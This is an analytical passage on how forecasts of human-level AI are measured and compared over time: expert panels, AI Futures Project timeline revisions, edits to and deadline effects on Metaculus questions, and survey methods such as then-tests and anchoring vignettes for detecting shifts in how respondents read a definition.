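The AGI question relies on the panel's own future judgement, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2045 might answer 2050 to allow time for colleagues to agree. An earlier question of this type, which asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, caused confusion. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the institute first presented the predicted shares as probabilities and changed its description after criticism. The AGI question avoids that problem because panelists state a probability directly.

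The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on the survey in May and June 2026, covers catastrophes, cybercrime and limits on the release of AI models, and reports no new AGI date. The following survey was planned to cover AI's benefits. Because there is only one set of answers, the dates 2050 and 2047 show where the panel stood in spring 2026 but not whether its forecasts were moving earlier or later.

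### Forecasters who revise in public

A panel can be as small as one person who repeatedly forecasts the same defined event. Members of the AI Futures Project do this every few months and explain their revisions. One of their milestones is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's 50% date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The shift was only about a year and a half, but it shortened the remaining wait by roughly 40%, a slightly larger percentage than the drop in the ESPAI's wait for HLMI between 2022 and 2023.

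Their reasons show what can change while a definition stays fixed. Some are new evidence, such as measurements of newly released models. Another is a lower estimate of what the milestone requires. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because a recent model had impressed him. He did change his mind about when the milestone will arrive, but part of that change comes from thinking it requires less capability, not from thinking AI is improving faster.

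*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the forecast timelines had shortened only slightly by August. The definition was nearly the same but now referred to "the leading AI company". The method had changed more, as the group now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers rather than the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The small shift could therefore be the combined result of a larger change in the evidence and an opposite effect from the new method.

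The latest revision concerns a more demanding milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". Roughly, a company reaches it when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's 50% date had therefore moved earlier by about a year or more in under three months. The others' dates must have moved further, because his had been the earliest in the group.

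They attribute the change to an estimate by METR, an evaluation organisation, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much, so the two forecasts are strictly comparable only if the August one made the same assumption.

These revisions are better documented than anything in the large surveys, but they come from a few colleagues who share models and evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters. Both milestones also concern work inside AI companies, which could automate their programmers and researchers years before machines can do every job. A one-year shift in either date therefore doesn't imply a one-year shift in the date of AGI.

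## Long-running questions on forecasting platforms

A survey or panel records a forecast on the day someone asks for it. A question on a forecasting platform can stay open for decades, and users can change their answers on any day. If the question's text never changed, forecasts from any two dates could be compared directly. However, the platform's staff can edit an open question, and the graph of forecasts then continues without a break.

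A Metaculus question has a title, background and resolution criteria. Users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or draw a curve that spreads their probability over future dates if the question asks when something will happen. Metaculus takes the median of yes-or-no forecasts. For date questions, it averages the curves and publishes the date by which the average gives a 50% probability, much as the ESPAI does.

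Recent forecasts count for more. Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (*n*), and gives forecast number *i* a weight proportional to

*e^√i*

On a question with *n* forecasters, a recent forecast loses about 40% of its weight, relative to the newest one, after √*n* more people have forecast. With 1,900 forecasters, that takes about 44 new forecasts. The published AGI date can move noticeably within days, even if most users haven't looked at the question for months.

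### The parity question

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) is the oldest of three long-running Metaculus questions on human-level AI. It opened on 1 December 2016 and asks for a yes-or-no forecast on an exam. Anthony is the username of Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the platform. Forecasting closes at the start of 2035, and Metaculus plans to settle the question at the start of 2040.

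Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a market on another forecasting site, quotes the rules of the exam. Three expert interviewers question a machine and three humans for two hours by text, image, speech or other means. The humans are graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from top-25 research universities. All four get the same questions, which the interviewers design to favour the humans. The candidates may use the internet but not consult other people, and a neutral third party marks the answers blind. Metaculus forecasters are to assume that such an exam takes place, and the answer is yes if the machine outscores at least two of the three students.

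This is a narrower achievement than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because a machine could pass without being able to cook, drive or run a project for a month.

### Two questions about general AI

The other two questions ask for a date. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) on 23 August 2020. Aguirre wrote the first and the researcher Matthew Barnett the second. Each has four criteria, and a single system must meet them all:

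| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Level of difficulty | A typical college-educated person could do all of it easily | At least some people could do each part |
| Conversation | Consistently pass the kind of Turing test required for the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
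| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in the coding benchmark APPS, at the first attempt |
| Games or robotics | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of under 100 hours of play | Follow instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent |
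| Unity | Able, for example, to explain its answers and describe its progress in the game | Able, for example, to explain its answers and describe its progress on the model |

Winograd schemas are sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges actively try to expose the machine.

80,000 Hours argues that the general AI definition is both too lenient and too strict. It is too lenient because it doesn't require a system to pursue a long project or have new scientific ideas. It is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, so machines might do remote office work before one can build the model Ferrari. A shift in this forecast may therefore partly reflect news about robotics.

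### How a benchmark's date reveals an edit

Nobody can name a benchmark before it exists. If the criteria mention one that appeared after the question opened, someone must have edited them.

The general AI question fails this test. APPS appeared in May 2021, nine months after the question opened. The paper that introduced the Hendrycks question set dates from September 2020, about two weeks after the opening. At least two of the four criteria must therefore have been changed since then.

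The wording of the robotics criterion probably isn't original either, since it describes the model car as "circa-2021", an odd phrase for an author writing in August 2020. In an online discussion of how to define general AI, one participant quoted proposals to replace the first two criteria of a question with the two-hour Turing test and the model car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, has a Turing test criterion whose opening matches the proposed text. If the proposals were for this question, all four criteria may have been rewritten.

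The edit that added APPS happened in or after May 2021. The phrase "circa-2021" suggests the same year, but someone could have written it in early 2022. The present criteria were probably in place by spring 2023, when The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* described the question as including a two-hour Turing test, the assembly of a car, and high expertise in various fields.

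The same test shows no sign of later editing in the weakly general question, since the WinoGrande data set it mentions appeared in 2019, before the question opened. The text could still have been edited, because an editor can change a percentage or delete a sentence without mentioning anything more recent than the question.

Old copies provide better evidence. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full question. The page is dated 18 January 2020, but the copy is from March 2023, so it can't establish the question's original wording. But forum users had quoted the criteria by summer 2020, and their quotations match the 2023 copy in all four criteria and in the definition of a unified system. One undated quotation lacks the Winograd criterion. It may come from an earlier version, or the user may have left the criterion out.

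The question's title and the term it defines did change. In 2020 the criteria defined "an artificial general intelligence", and by March 2023 they defined an "AI system". The question's web address still contains an older title, which referred to the first "artificial general intelligence system" without the word "weakly". People who forecast from the title alone would presumably give an earlier date for a weakly general system than for AGI, so the new title could have moved the forecast slightly earlier even if nobody's views had changed.

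The parity question mentions no benchmark or product whose release date could reveal a later edit. The exam rules quoted on Manifold are consistent with a text from 2016, but that doesn't prove the text stayed the same.

### Clarifications that change the meaning

Staff can also leave the criteria unchanged but explain how they will apply them, and such a note can matter as much as an edit. The March 2023 copy of the weakly general question contains no such notes. Under its dispute procedure, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote.

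In the Manifold version of the parity question, the market's creator added a clarification that changes the original rules on internet access. Those rules give everyone full access to the internet and assume that the machine being tested is not available there. In 2016 this mostly meant that students could look things up. Now they could ask a chatbot, and the machine would have to beat humans who had AI help. Under the clarification, participants may not consult other AI systems but may run ordinary web searches, and the organisers should try to hide AI-generated answers in the results.

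That note makes the exam easier than a literal reading of the original rules would. The market also differs in that, if nobody runs the exam, it settles at its author's estimate of the chance that an existing system could pass. Its 74% forecast for a pass before 2030 therefore doesn't belong in the Metaculus series.

### A contest that no longer runs

One of the four criteria in the weakly general question refers to the Loebner Silver Prize, which nobody can win any more. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges held typed conversations with a program and a human and tried to tell which was which. Its Silver Prize was for a program that the judges could not distinguish from a person in text. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post about this criterion, the last contest took place in 2019 in a very different format. The post describes the criterion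 as the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent.

The contest had already ended when the question opened in January 2020, although forecasters couldn't have known that at the time. The criterion still applies because it accepts any test "of the type" that would win the prize, but someone has to organise such a test or the developers have to state credibly that their system would pass. Forecasters must estimate how long that will take as well as when the ability will arrive. This probably makes the published dates somewhat later, and it weakens the link between the forecast and progress in AI.

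The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, which was tied more closely to the contest, resolved as "Ambiguous".

The American SAT also moved from paper to computer in 2024, but the criterion specifies exams from about 2015 to 2020, which still exist. The limit on training data is a bigger obstacle, because a model trained on much of the web has very likely seen more than ten SAT exams. It could answer every question correctly and still fail the criterion if it is read literally. Forecasters who expect a lenient ruling should give earlier dates than those who expect a strict one, even if they agree about the technology.

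### The forecasts from year to year

The autumn rows below compare the questions at about the same point each year. The other rows give readings from when the questions opened, from years without an autumn figure, and from spring 2022, just before the largest drop.

| When | Weakly general AI: 50% date | General AI: 50% date | Parity before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, around opening | 2050 | about 2070 | – |
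| Autumn 2020 | 2032 | – | – |
| Autumn 2021 | 2047 | – | – |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | – |
| Autumn 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | – |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | – |
| Autumn 2024 | – | – | 97.5% |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 96% |
| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | – |

The opening date for weakly general AI and both dates for each spring come from The Decoder. The opening date for general AI is approximate because 80,000 Hours reports it only as 50 years away in 2020. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post about a 2022 forecasting tournament, recorded both dates for 31 October 2022.

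In late October 2025, the forecast date for Anthony's Metaculus question on weakly general AI was 17 October 2027. A year later, it was 3 September 2027, and the forecast date for the general AI question was 8 November 2030.

The forecast for weakly general AI fell 18 years during 2020, rose 15 years by the following autumn, and then fell 19 years in one year. The number of forecasters also grew, from about 20 at the start to 747 in spring 2023 and 1,800 in October 2026, so some of these movements may come from who joined and who left.

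Most of the 2022 fall in the Metaculus forecasts came before the release of ChatGPT at the end of November. From spring to 31 October, the general AI forecast moved about 17 years earlier and the weakly general forecast about 14 or 15. The ESPAI's 13-year shift cannot be dated that closely. Adding "weakly" to the title of the weakly general question is unlikely to be the main cause of its fall, since the general AI forecast also fell without that change.

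A single reading can mislead by several years. The general AI forecast was June 2036 at one point in July 2022 and July 2043 in September. Measuring the shift from July instead of September would make it seven years smaller.

The speed of the change surprised Metaculus users. In July 2020 the site opened *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first …* (2020), a question about when its top forecasters would expect AGI to arrive, as of July 2022. It presumably referred to the weakly general question, because the other one didn't exist yet. When forecasting closed in April 2022, the median forecast was May 2035. Just over two months later, the answer turned out to be June 2030, earlier than the lower quartile of the forecasts.

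Metaculus' forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* has continued to move in 2026. It was February 2033 in June and 15 April 2030 in November, more than two years earlier. The question's page lists reasons for an earlier or later date, including the AI Futures Project's November update, which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### The shift under constant wording

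The table below separates comparisons with the same criteria from those that cross an edit. All of them end in late October 2026.

| Question and starting point | Criteria | Shift in the 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general, early 2020 | Probably constant | About 22 years earlier |
| Weakly general, autumn 2020 | Apparently constant | About 5 years earlier |
| Weakly general, autumn 2021 | Apparently constant | About 20 years earlier |
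| Weakly general, spring 2023 | Apparently constant | 20 months later |
| General, 2020 | Edited | About 39 years earlier |
| General, spring 2022 | Probably constant | About 27 years earlier |
| General, spring 2023 | Apparently constant | About 1 year earlier |

The size of the shift depends greatly on the starting date, even when the criteria stay constant. The weakly general series shifted by about five years if measured from autumn 2020, but by four times as much if measured from autumn 2021. On both questions, nearly all of the lasting shift took place between spring 2022 and spring 2023.

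In the best-known summary of these forecasts, 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus estimate for AGI fell from 50 years away to five in four years. Sarma and colleagues repeat both figures. This 45-year drop measures the expected wait, which shrinks as time passes even if the forecast date stays the same. The forecast date itself moved about 40 years, from about 2070 to about 2030. The 2070 forecast also predates the edit that added APPS and the Hendrycks questions to the criteria. The longest period in which the criteria probably stayed the same begins in 2021 or early 2022, and the forecast shifted by about 27 years during that period.

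The edit doesn't necessarily account for the other 12 or 13 years, since forecasters may also have changed their minds between 2020 and spring 2022. To separate the two effects, Metaculus would have had to keep the old version of the question open alongside the new one.

The two questions show how much forecasts on one platform at one time can differ because of wording. In spring 2022, users put general AI about 15 years after weakly general AI. The gap fell to 12 years by that autumn, six by spring 2023, and three by October 2026. An analyst who compared the spring 2022 forecast for general AI with the spring 2023 forecast for weakly general AI would report that the expected date of AGI had moved 31 years earlier in a year. The forecast for general AI actually moved 26 years earlier, and the forecast for weakly general AI moved 17 years earlier.

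Different people can also give very different forecasts under the same definition. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, 33 superforecasters answered a question about AGI that, according to 80,000 Hours, used the Metaculus definition. Their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048. In October of that year, Metaculus users gave general AI a 50% chance by 2040.

### Correcting for a fixed deadline

The parity question needs a further adjustment because its deadline stays at 2040. Each year that passes without the event leaves less time for it to happen, so the probability should fall even if nobody becomes more pessimistic.

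The simplest model assumes a constant yearly rate *h*. Seen from year *t*, the probability of arrival by year *T* is then

*p = 1 − exp(−h(T − t))*

and the rate implied by a forecast is

*h = −ln(1 − p) / (T − t)*

Suppose that forecasters at the start of 2017 had given parity a 60% chance by 2040, with 23 years left. That implies a rate of about 4% a year. If they still believed in that rate ten years later, with 13 years left, they should give parity only about a 40% chance by 2040.

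An unchanged 60% at that point would mean forecasters had raised the rate to about 7% a year. The wait for a 50% chance would have fallen from 17 years to 10, but the year it was reached would still have moved from 2034 to 2036, because ten years had passed without the event.

The size of the correction depends on how much probability the forecasters had placed on the years that have passed. If *F(t)* was their original probability of arrival by year *t*, they should revise it to

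*(F(T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))*

A constant rate implies about a 33% chance of parity in the first ten years, and (60 − 33)/(100 − 33) gives the same 40%. But forecasters in 2017 might have given parity only a 5% chance before 2027, in which case their forecast for 2040 should have fallen only from 60% to 58%. A constant rate is convenient, but it probably exaggerates the correction for an event that forecasters initially thought was far away.

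The real figures leave much less room for a correction. In October 2024, Anthony's parity question stood at 97.5%, with just over 15 years left. This implies a rate of 0.24 per year, or about a 22% chance in any one year. At a constant rate, the forecast would have fallen to 96.7% by late November 2025, and the published forecast was 96%. More than half of the 1.5-point fall therefore comes from the passage of time, and rounding could explain much of the rest, so forecasters had hardly changed their minds.

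A forecast this close to 100% is also a poor measure of timing. Someone who confidently expects parity in 2028 and someone who confidently expects it in 2034 could both answer 96%. At that level, one percentage point changes the implied yearly rate by about 8%, compared with less than 3% for the invented 60% forecast. The implied rate also depends heavily on how the answers are combined. In October 2024 the mean forecast was 83.2%, which implies a rate of about 0.12, half the rate implied by the median.

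The correction grows as a deadline approaches. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) opened on 3 May 2020 and concerns a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In September 2025, with a little over four years left, its 524 forecasters gave an AI an 85% chance of passing. At a constant rate, their forecast should fall to about 77% a year later, while the parity forecast would lose less than one point over a similar period. A reader might mistake the eight-point drop in the Turing test forecast for disappointment with AI, even though the forecasters' view had not changed.

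### Dates that have already passed

Questions that ask for a date have no early deadline, but the passage of time affects them in a similar way. As months pass without a qualifying system, forecasters should remove the probability they had assigned to those months, which moves the 50% date later.

In mid-2025, Metaculus users gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 20 November 2025, 50% by 7 February 2027 and 75% by 4 December 2029. Linear interpolation between these dates puts about 37% of the probability before mid-June 2026. If users had ruled out the months before then and otherwise kept the same forecast, their 50% date would have moved to the date they had originally given 68%, around March 2029.

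In June 2026 the forecast was 23 June 2028, 16 months later than it had been the previous summer. Forecasters had probably become slightly more optimistic rather than more cautious, because an unchanged view would have produced a date roughly nine months later still.

This calculation assumes that no existing system will turn out to have qualified. Some forecasters evidently doubt that, since in late October 2026 the combined forecast put a quarter of its probability before 23 September 2026. Some of that probability may come from users who hadn't updated their forecasts. But a past date can also be a sensible answer, because the question resolves to the day when developers first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judges recognise it only later.

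## When unchanged wording comes to mean something different

When a Metaculus question keeps its original criteria but one of the tests in them becomes outdated, forecasters have to decide what that test now requires of a machine. The meaning of ordinary words can also change. Researchers who read "every task" or "human workers" in 2023 may have pictured something different from those who read the same words in 2016, and this would explain part of the shift in their forecasts. This is the main objection to comparing answers to identically worded questions, because checking the questionnaire for edits can't rule it out.

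The objection fits the formula for a false shift, with two readings of one text in place of two wordings:

*apparent change = change under the old reading + reading gap at the later date*

The reading gap is the difference between the dates that the same people would give under the old and new readings. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi says it makes no sense that researchers expect machines to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116. He would ignore the later date except to compare it with past and future answers to similar wording. That comparison is sound only if researchers keep misreading the question in the same way, because otherwise the reading gap would distort it.

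### Response shift in health research

Health researchers call this problem response shift. The idea came from educational measurement in the 1970s, according to *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer*. G. S. Howard and colleagues pointed out that comparing people's self-ratings before and after an intervention assumes their standard of judgement stayed the same.

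Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) described three forms of response shift in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*. A patient's internal scale can change, so that pain she once called severe now seems moderate. Her priorities can change, so that family matters more and sport less when she judges her life as a whole. Her concept of a good life can also change, perhaps to include independence she had always taken for granted. An AI researcher could likewise become stricter about what counts as "better", give more weight to physical tasks, or come to think of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a different kind of thing.

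Ring, Höfer and colleagues (2005), in *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, measured the effect in 117 patients in Dublin and Belfast who had lost all their teeth. Before getting new, high-quality dentures, each patient named the five most important areas of their life, rated how each was going, and divided 100 points among them by importance. The answers gave a quality-of-life score from 0 to 100. The average was 75.0 before treatment and 73.2 three months later, a change that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .33), so the dentures seemed to have made no difference to the patients' quality of life.

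The nurses then gave the patients a "then-test", which asks people to re-rate their earlier state by their present standard. They told patients not to try to remember how things had been, but to say how they *now* thought they had been doing at the first meeting. This second rating of the starting point averaged only 69.2. Measured from there, quality of life had improved by 4.0 points (*p* = .016):

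*−1.8 = +4.0 + (−5.8)*

On this reading, the patients' lives had improved by 4.0 points, but the original comparison did not show it because their starting score was 5.8 points lower by their new standard. What mattered to them had also changed, since 81% named at least one different area of life at three months.

The then-test has its own weakness, because patients who expect good dentures to help may infer that they must have been worse off before. Ring and colleagues did not control for errors of memory, and they acknowledge that if the original rating was more accurate, the treatment had no effect.

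The method would work even less well for AI forecasts. Respondents would have to say which date they would have given in 2022 if they had understood HLMI as they do now, while trying to ignore everything they have learned about AI since. The survey would also have to return to the same people, because only they can re-rate their earlier answers.

Response shift is usually small where researchers have looked for it. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*. Of these, 130 detected response shift, but in only 793 of the 4,868 effects they tested. The median change in respondents' internal scale was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and changes in their priorities or their concept of what was being measured rarely exceeded 0.15.

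A small effect could still matter for HLMI because researchers disagree so widely. If their individual 50% years had a standard deviation of 30 years, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be six years. However, the HLMI question should leave less room for drift than asking patients to rate their own lives. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that such patients have no external standard to check themselves against, whereas the HLMI definition describes events in the outside world.

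### The HLMI definition, phrase by phrase

Nobody appears to have measured how researchers' reading of the definition has changed since 2016. The discussion below is therefore argument, and it covers only whether a changed reading of each phrase could have moved the forecast dates earlier or later.

A researcher's answer to an identically worded question may change because they have new evidence or because they read the question differently. For example, if they saw ChatGPT and concluded that machines will learn plumbing sooner, they have changed their forecast. If they instead stopped counting plumbing as a task, they are now answering a different question.

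The phrase "human workers" may now suggest people with AI assistants, which many workers have but few people would have pictured in 2016. A respondent may therefore compare a machine alone with a person using a similar machine. That standard is harder for the machine to meet, because the person does better as long as they add anything useful. The cost condition is also harder to meet, since an assisted worker gets more done for the same wage. This change in meaning would push forecast dates later. Later question writers avoided it by tying the human standard to a named year, such as 2019 or 2025. The human standard can be unclear even within a single survey. One expert wrote to Müller and Bostrom that they could not say what a "typical human" was, though they eventually agreed to answer.

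**"Every task."** The set of tasks has grown since 2016. The 2023 survey included fine-tuning a large language model, which was nobody's job when AI Impacts wrote the definition. The date for every task is the date of the last one:

*T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)*

Adding a task to the list can therefore make the date later, but never earlier. Dropping obsolete tasks can make it earlier, but only if one of them would have been the last task AI managed to do.

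Researchers may also now think of different tasks when they read the question. The definition covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones, as thezvi stresses. But from testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people think of physical work when they read about occupations and not when they read about tasks. If talk about chatbots has made "task" sound more like something done at a screen, more respondents will now leave out physical work and give earlier dates.

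A reader in 2016 might have taken "unaided machines" to mean robots or programs built for one purpose, while a reader in late 2023 probably thought of a chatbot. It is debatable whether a chatbot is unaided, because someone has to tell it what to do. Respondents who count a prompted chatbot as unaided are forecasting an easier event, so they should give earlier dates than those who count prompting as help. Others may now expect one general system to do everything, although the definition allows many specialised machines, and this would also make their dates later.

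The question asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues" without "major negative disruption". When AI does part of the research, a literal reader could take the first phrase to mean that progress continues at the pace of human scientists, and so leave out any speed-up from AI and give a later date. The same reader might exclude futures in which AI takes over research entirely, which are the ones where HLMI would arrive soonest. The second phrase may have the opposite effect. In 2016, it suggested war or economic collapse. After the open letters and first regulations of 2023, some respondents may have counted a legally imposed pause as a disruption too, and ignoring that possibility would make their dates earlier.

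These effects can't simply be added up, but their timing helps rule some out. AI assistants and new kinds of work spread gradually, and both would push dates later, so neither can explain why the forecast fell by 13 years in fourteen months. A change in meaning could explain that only if it was sudden and made the event easier to achieve. The most plausible changes of this kind are that respondents began to read "task" as screen work and "unaided machines" as chatbots. ChatGPT could have caused both within months. If the changes that push dates later had a larger effect over that period, researchers' forecasts of the original event moved earlier by more than 13 years.

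### Checking the objection against similar questions

A defender of like-for-like comparison can reply that if respondents came to read the phrases in the HLMI definition differently, forecasts should have shifted similarly on other questions that share those phrases, and much less on questions without them.

The question most similar to HLMI is full automation of labor (FAOL), whose definition also uses the phrases "unaided machines" and "human workers". Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast waits for HLMI and FAOL both fell by 35%. This could have happened because respondents read the shared phrases differently or because they changed their minds about when AI would reach these milestones, and the matching falls don't show which. The changes from 2016 to 2022 are slightly more informative. The HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date at least 26 years later, whereas a change in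 how people read the shared phrases should have moved both dates in the same direction. But only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so noise could easily have hidden the effect of a modest change in reading.

The questions on specific tasks make a better test because their standard, feasibility for a leading lab, contains none of the four phrases. Grace and colleagues found that the average date for these tasks moved one year earlier. If the 2023 shift had come entirely from new readings of the four phrases, the task forecasts should not have moved.

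The one-year shift in the task forecasts is proportionally larger than it looks beside 13 years, because most of the tasks were only a few years away to begin with. Counting the time between the surveys, the average wait for a task shortened by about 2.2 years. If the typical task had been eight years away, that is a 27% cut. The same percentage cut would shorten the wait for HLMI from 37 years to 27 and move its date from 2060 to about 2051, which accounts for nine of the 13 years. If the typical task had been six years away, the cut would be 37% and would account for the whole shift. By this rough calculation, a change in how researchers read the question could explain up to four years of the shift. The calculation assumes that researchers shortened near and distant forecasts by the same percentage.

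Even a concrete task can include a word whose meaning depends on when the question is asked. One such task is proving theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", where "today" refers to a later year in each round. If AI raises the standard for publication, the task becomes harder even though its description stays the same.

Evidence from outside the researcher surveys also counts against the objection. In 2022, Metaculus users moved their forecast date for general AI earlier, and most of that shift came before ChatGPT appeared, so the chatbot can't have changed what those forecasters pictured.

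One comparison is consistent with people reading the question more strictly over time. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the panel's HLMI date moved later, while new respondents gave earlier dates for most individual milestones. We would expect these answers if people had become more optimistic about particular tasks but had also come to think that "every task" demands more. However, the two sets of answers came from different people, the team had reworded the milestones, and the panel's change could be chance.

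### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people, to find out whether respondents mean different things by the same answer. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents then rated the people in several vignettes on the same five-point scale. In one vignette, Moses lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote, and "suffers in silence".

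Moses has the same amount of influence whoever rates him, so differences in his ratings show that people use the scale differently. A simple correction replaces each person's answer with its position among their own ratings of the vignettes. Three vignettes give seven positions, from below the lowest rating (1) and equal to it (2) up to above the highest (7), and *J* vignettes give 2*J* + 1.

In the raw answers, the 430 Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the 551 Mexican respondents, whose country had recently voted out its ruling party in a free election. The correction reversed that order. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say in government below that of Moses.

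The method assumes that people rate the vignettes by the same standard they use for themselves, and that everyone understands each vignette in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among older adults in eight countries and found that neither held between countries.

HLMI needs a different version, because King and colleagues correct the use of the answer scale and assume that everyone reads the question itself alike. A year means the same to every respondent, and the doubt is about the event. A survey team could instead describe some concrete situations and ask whether each one satisfies the question. These are invented examples:

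| Situation to classify | Phrase it tests |
|---|---|
| Machines do all office work better and more cheaply than people, but no robot can repair a burst pipe | "Every task" |
| Machines outdo anyone who works alone, but a person using the same machines does better still | "Human workers" |
| Machines do everything better and more cheaply, once a person has told them each morning what to do | "Unaided machines" |
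| AI systems developed these machines after human scientists had largely stopped doing research | "Human scientific activity continues" |

If 20% of respondents accepted the first situation as HLMI in one round and 40% in the next, more of them would be reading "every task" as screen work, and that change in reading would account for part of any shift to an earlier date. King and colleagues note that the vignettes need only go to a random part of the sample, and that a repeated survey can include them in only some rounds.

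Studies of repeated vignettes have had mixed results. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) had 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rate 16 vignettes, and 93 of the patients rated them again three to six months later. Each patient's two ratings agreed poorly, but the group's average changed significantly for only three vignettes. Topp and colleagues concluded that vignettes might not be suitable for detecting response shift. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, by contrast, found only small changes in each patient's ratings. Poor individual agreement matters less for an AI survey, because the aim is to find out whether the whole group's interpretation has changed, and random individual changes largely cancel out in a large group.

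### Parallel wordings and direct questions

Another design gives the original HLMI question to one random half of the sample and a clarified version to the other. The clarified version could specify workers without AI help and say outright that physical tasks count. A single round shows how far apart the two versions are. To measure drift, the team has to repeat both in a later round and compare the changes:

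*drift = (O₂ − O₁) − (C₂ − C₁)*

Here *O* is the 50% year under the original wording, *C* is the 50% year under the clarified wording, and the numbers mark the rounds. Suppose the original question gives 2045 and then 2044, while the clarified one gives 2040 and then 2034. The drift is −1 − (−6), or five years later. Researchers now expect the same event six years earlier, but they also read the original wording more strictly, so their answer to the original question moves only one year earlier. This calculation assumes that the clarified wording keeps its meaning between rounds, but that could change too.

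*Forecasting AI Progress* used an old and a new HLMI definition in one round but did not assign them at random. Only people who had taken the 2016 survey received the old one. AI Impacts randomly assigns its questions on tasks and occupations in every round, but neither set of questions can serve as a stable baseline for comparing years, because researchers may read both differently from one year to the next.

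The most direct approach is to ask respondents what they pictured. When AI Impacts prepares its survey, it has test respondents talk through what they think the questions mean. Repeating those interviews with the unchanged HLMI question before each round, and publishing the results, would document how interpretations of it change. thezvi asked for similar questions in the survey itself, including one on how researchers would describe a world in which all human labor is automated.

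No survey on the arrival of human-level AI appears to have used anchoring vignettes. Among AI surveys, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closest. It reports that AI researchers and members of the public first said which mental capacities a system needs to have consciousness, sentience or agency, then predicted when AI would have those capacities. Repeating the survey could show whether people who changed their predicted dates had also changed their idea of what the word requires.

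Asking respondents what a term means before asking for a forecast can change the forecast. Müller and Bostrom tried to get their respondents thinking about what HLMI involves before asking for a date. In a long-running series, it would be safer to ask for the date first and then ask what respondents had in mind when they gave it.

Interviews also need careful interpretation. Researchers inferred response shift in all 14 qualitative studies reviewed in *Response shifting*, a far higher rate than in the statistical tests. When Topp and colleagues had patients think aloud while rating the vignettes, the patients' explanations did not show whether anyone's way of judging had changed.

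FAOL respondents already name occupations they think are likely to be among the last automated, which gives some evidence of what researchers picture. Sorting the 2022 answers into the categories that Grace and colleagues used for 2023 would show whether researchers changed their minds about which work is hardest to automate during the fourteen months in which their forecasts moved most.
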